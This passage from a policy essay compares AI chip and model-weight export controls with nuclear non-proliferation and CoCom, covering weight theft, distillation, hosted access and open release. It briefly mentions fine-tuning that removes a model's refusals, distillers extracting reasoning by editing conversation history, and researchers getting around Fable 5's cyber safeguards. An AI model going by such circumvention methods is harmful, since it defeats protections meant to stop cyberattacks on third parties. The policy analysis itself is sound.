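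China's position is the most serious difference. It is already one of the two leading AI powers and makes its own chips, so the United States can't treat it as the NPT treated countries without the bomb. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to the best chips by accepting verification. He also thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. Chinese leaders would then have to trust inspectors from a group organised by their main rival.

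One of the works in Hatz's review compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The NPT became possible after the two powers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. On this argument, the United States and China would need a similar shared interest to agree on AI controls.

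Hatz thinks critics put too much weight on such differences. A comparison can give people concepts for discussing a new problem, warn them about policies that are unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to consider, even when nobody should copy the original policy. This is partly persuasive, and the inspection problem above is an example of a useful difference. However, Hatz selected works that explicitly used nuclear history to offer lessons for AI. The review can show how these works use the comparison, but it can't show how often the comparison leads governments to better decisions.

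### Is CoCom the closer precedent?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, may be a better guide to the chip controls on China. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Its members, eventually seventeen, kept lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. Each government issued its own export licences, but for many listed items it needed every other member's consent before allowing a sale to a Communist country.

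Like the chip controls, CoCom tried to preserve a military lead over rivals that already had advanced industries and nuclear weapons. It also measured computers by processing speed and had to raise its limits as ordinary machines improved. Officials argued repeatedly about whether a product was still advanced enough to control, as American officials now argue about the H200.

CoCom also had familiar enforcement problems. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling equipment using false export papers. American officials said the equipment helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers, although others disputed how much. The Soviet bloc also copied American computers, including IBM's System/360, but remained behind in computing. Its economic system was probably partly responsible, so CoCom's effect is as hard to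 isolate as that of the nuclear controls.

The comparison with CoCom has limits. The Soviet economy was largely separate from the West's, while China is a major market for chip companies and supplies minerals that their manufacturers need. The United States and its allies also have no agreed procedure for deciding on exceptions, as CoCom did. The United States can license H200s for China without asking the Netherlands or Japan, even while it asks both governments to restrict their own companies' sales. CoCom's members often resented American pressure, but they could veto an American request for an exception.

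For sales to China, CoCom is therefore the closer precedent. It is less helpful for Malaysia, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, where the United States wants its companies to sell chips but also wants to know where they go and who uses them. Nuclear suppliers faced that problem with most of their customers, and their rules on inspection and retransfer are more relevant to these countries than an embargo. A ban on sales to China also depends on such rules, because it will not hold if chips can reach Chinese companies through third countries.

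## Model weights and the control of technology that can be copied

Chip controls apply to physical objects. Someone has to ship an H200 to Shenzhen, and an inspector could count it there. Model weights are a computer file, so they are more like the centrifuge drawings that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands to Pakistan than like the centrifuges themselves.

### Why a file is harder to control than a chip

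Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending it takes:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

That is a little over two hours, and the file does not pass through customs. IAEA inspectors look for missing material, and the same method could work for numbered chips. It would not detect the theft of weights, because a thief copies them and leaves the original in place. The developer has to detect the copying, for example by noticing unusual network traffic.

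If a developer publishes a model's weights, most legal control over them also ends, because American export rules exempt published software and technology. The London guidelines similarly exempted technical data that was already public.

Copied weights are a bigger problem than copied drawings in one respect, because drawings are of little use without a factory. Khan's team spent years buying parts, learning to copy them and getting the machines to run. Whoever copies a set of weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model would need 13 of them. Two ordinary servers with eight chips each would hold it, with some room for working data. Those 16 chips are far below the limit of about 750 in the November 2026 rule on rentals. Chip controls can limit how many people use a copied model at once, but they can hardly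 stop someone from running it.

Whoever obtains a copy of the weights would still need training methods, data and a large cluster to build a better model.

### The American threshold of January 2025

The United States has written only one general control on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would also have required chip licences worldwide, created entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced "closed" models, whose developers have not published the weights. BIS feared that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

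The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the initial one. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS considered the amount of training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If each chip achieves 40% of that speed in practice, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

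An exporter would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would have presumed approval for a list of allies and denial for everyone else, according to National Law Review. Companies from the listed countries could have given their permanent employees access without a separate licence for each foreign national. The rule also set security conditions for storing some advanced models in riskier places, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted to rent computing power to train a covered model, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

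Published weights were exempt, and they also raised the threshold for everyone else. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If the leading published model had used 3 × 10^26 operations, the rule would have worked like this:

| Model | Training operations | Licence needed to export the weights? |
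|---|---|---|
| Closed | 5 × 10^25 | No, below the basic threshold |
| Closed | 2 × 10^26 | No, below the leading published model |
| Closed | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Published | 3 × 10^26 | No, whatever the number |

The moving threshold made sense, because there is little point in licensing a file that is weaker than one anybody can download. But it let other developers, apparently including Chinese ones, loosen an American control by publishing a large model. The number of training operations was also likely to become a worse proxy for capability over time. If developers learn to get the same performance from less training, models as capable as those once controlled will fall below a fixed number of operations.

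According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule. Nobody therefore knows whether licensing would have kept any weights from spreading.

### Two earlier attempts to control information

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 listing of "intrusion software" the closest precedent for export controls on a category of software. For controls on research ideas, he points to the American doctrine that nuclear weapon designs are "born secret". Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

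The Wassenaar members wanted to stop companies from selling hacking tools to repressive governments. They added products that create, deliver or control intrusion software to their control list, along with the technology for developing it. Security researchers objected that they exchange much the same information to find and fix flaws. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, dropped it after these objections, and brought a narrower version into force only in 2022. By then the members had exempted information shared to disclose software vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

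The listing did give governments a legal basis for refusing sales. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to police and intelligence agencies around the world. But the Israeli company NSO Group kept exporting its Pegasus spyware with the approval of its government, which is not a Wassenaar member. The control could restrain an identifiable company if its government was willing to refuse sales, but it did little about code that was already circulating.

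Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has seen it. Secrecy still failed to protect the basic ideas. Soviet spies obtained the American plutonium bomb design in 1945. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only public literature, and they produced a credible design in about three years. In 1979, the government won a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information.

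Secrecy probably did more to protect the details of weapon design. Iraq's engineers still had unsolved design problems in 1991, after years of work. Leaks also mattered less, because anyone with a good design still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone with a copy of a model needs a few chips, which are much easier to find.

A "born secret" rule for AI research would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders could hardly detect small experiments. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out around half of the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He adds that many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones, so a group trying to advance the state of the art would probably need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

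### Open release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open models, warns that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards. One method is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes how the model behaves. A model that originally refuses to help with an attack may provide that help after someone else fine-tunes it.

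The supplier therefore has nearly all of its control before it publishes the weights. It can test the model, keep some material out of the training data, or decide not to release it. After publication, governments can act only on what users still need from others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is large quantities of chips, though these matter more to a company serving millions of customers than to a small group with one harmful purpose.

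Withholding a model also achieves less if someone else soon publishes one that is nearly as good. Scher thought in 2026 that the knowledge available from the open-source community was "perhaps several months behind the frontier". This is a rough estimate of the gap in methods, not models, but it fits the reception of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that July. A few months can be valuable to people who repair software, but officials hoped nuclear controls would gain them years.

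Kimi K3 also prompted an argument in Washington about Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged copying from American models. The industry campaigned against a ban, and Nvidia signed open letters opposing restrictions. Singh reports that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Congress might make downloading and using the models illegal. Removing them from the internet altogether would be difficult.

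By mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over the alleged copying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (the newsletter CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a more limited response: technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors.

A ban on downloading Chinese models would be an unusual supplier control, because it would restrict what Americans may receive from a rival that gives its product away. The nuclear suppliers worried that France would undercut them on safeguards, but France charged for its plants and attached conditions. A ban might protect American users from hidden flaws in Chinese models, or American companies from cheap competition, but it would not stop people in other countries from downloading the models.

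### Theft

Security is the supplier's main defence against theft, and it has to hold all the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and argues that governments should also treat the protection of weights as a non-proliferation measure. Its main concern is terrorists and small hostile states. It describes repairing known flaws in a developer's computers as a technical job, and as easier than dealing with insiders who steal, employees who leak a model out of conviction, and security rules that slow everyone's work.

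Khan was an insider of the first kind, and AI companies may find a determined state even harder to stop. Scher writes that corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers. If he is right, a developer can keep its weights from criminals and weaker governments but should expect that a major power could steal them. Export licensing would not help much against theft, because it only controls transfers that the developer chooses to make.

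A stolen model is also more useful than stolen centrifuge drawings, because it already contains the result of its developers' skill. Its new owner might run it badly or slowly at first, but would not have to rediscover how to train it. But models become outdated faster than centrifuges, so a country that stole one in 2026 would probably want to steal or build another within a year or two.

### Training on another model's answers

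A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model, which has different weights but some of the original's abilities.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. In October 2026 it reported industrial-scale attempts, in which users allegedly sent large volumes of requests to extract the models' reasoning as well as their answers. It responded by stopping users from editing conversation history, which had been one way to extract the reasoning, and by separating older models more strictly from newer ones. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account of the scale needs independent confirmation.

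A supplier has more control over distillation than over theft, because the copying happens through its own service. It can check who its customers are, limit their queries, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and close suspicious accounts. But it cannot distinguish with certainty between a heavy user and someone patiently copying the model, particularly if the copier spreads queries over many accounts. It also has no practical way to recover answers it has already given.

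A presumption of copying, like the "same type" rule in the London guidelines, would be harsh on AI developers. Many of them train similar models on similar data, including public text generated by other models, so resemblance is weak evidence of copying. An AI company can ban distillation in its terms of use, but may find the ban hard to enforce against a firm in China.

### Hosted access

A developer can sell the use of a model and keep the weights. The customer sends a question over a network, and the developer runs the model on computers it controls and sends back only the answer. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

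Like renting out computing power, selling access to a model without releasing its weights resembles selling enriched fuel without the enrichment plant. The developer can also examine each request and refuse some. But an imitator can learn a little from each of the model's answers, whereas buyers of enriched fuel learned nothing from it about enrichment.

Anthropic's two leading models of June 2026 show how a developer can offer different abilities to different customers. Mythos 5 was very capable at cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic limited access to a small group because attackers might misuse it. The company released Fable 5 to the public, which Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* describes as a limited version of Mythos. Fable had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and Anthropic kept its customers' data for 30 days to investigate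 attempts to bypass those safeguards.

Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards and gained access to the abilities they restricted. On 12 June, within days of Fable's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

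Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique the company reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argues that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government had given the company no written details of its concern.

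It is doubtful whether the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user never sees the weights. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to technology is not a release.

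The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because an engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. On this reading, American law can probably control the transfer of unpublished weights, but its authority over answers from hosted models is weak. A company sued on 23 June, partly on these grounds.

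The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports what Anthropic had agreed to in return: it would search its models for security weaknesses and fix them, work on standards for later models, and tell the government when it saw malicious use. A group of trusted cyber-defence partners had regained access to Mythos earlier. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, at first with a cap on use.

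Access to Fable could be cut off during the nineteen days because Anthropic hosted the model. Had Anthropic published the weights, neither the company nor the government could have switched the model off, and the newly discovered trick would have worked on every copy permanently. But hosting also meant that customers in allied countries lost a product overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. The United States gave Brazil a reason to seek other suppliers when it made Brazil's fuel contracts conditional in 1974, and a bank or ministry that had built its software on Fable had a similar reason to look for an alternative that nobody in Washington could turn off.

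### The case for open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can keep using it, whatever its developer or the developer's government later decides. Open models also let researchers study a system's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments. With a hosted model, the developer can prevent such repetition by changing or withdrawing the model. Despite its warnings, *Beyond the Binary* credits open models with enabling breakthrough research.

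The strategic argument is that buyers will use open models anyway. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model and many cannot afford to depend entirely on proprietary ones, so they will adapt an open model to their own language and laws. If the United States shut down its open developers, these users would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress would probably not slow. The nuclear suppliers faced the same problem when India's fuel orders and Argentina's reactor orders went to sellers with easier terms.

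There is also a security argument for open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours a mix of open and closed models because this lets defensive tools spread widely. A hospital or small software company is unlikely to be any developer's trusted partner, but it can download an open model and use it to find flaws in its own systems. Attackers can download the same model, so the argument depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find, and small organisations are often slow to do so.

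Another article in Just Security notes that a licence requirement would end open access to models, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. It adds that export controls would do little about domestic misuse, and recommends judging each model separately. The Tech Policy Press article on the industry campaign also argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks that it proposes for developers of closed ones.

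Judging models one at a time seems right, because the case for openness is very strong for most of them and much weaker for a few. If comparable weights are already public, withholding another set protects nobody. The case is weaker for the first model that can do something new and dangerous, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software faster than people can repair them. Its developer could host it under conditions and publish the weights once the repairs are done. If open models really are only months behind, users would not have to wait long, but the developer could not count on having much time either.
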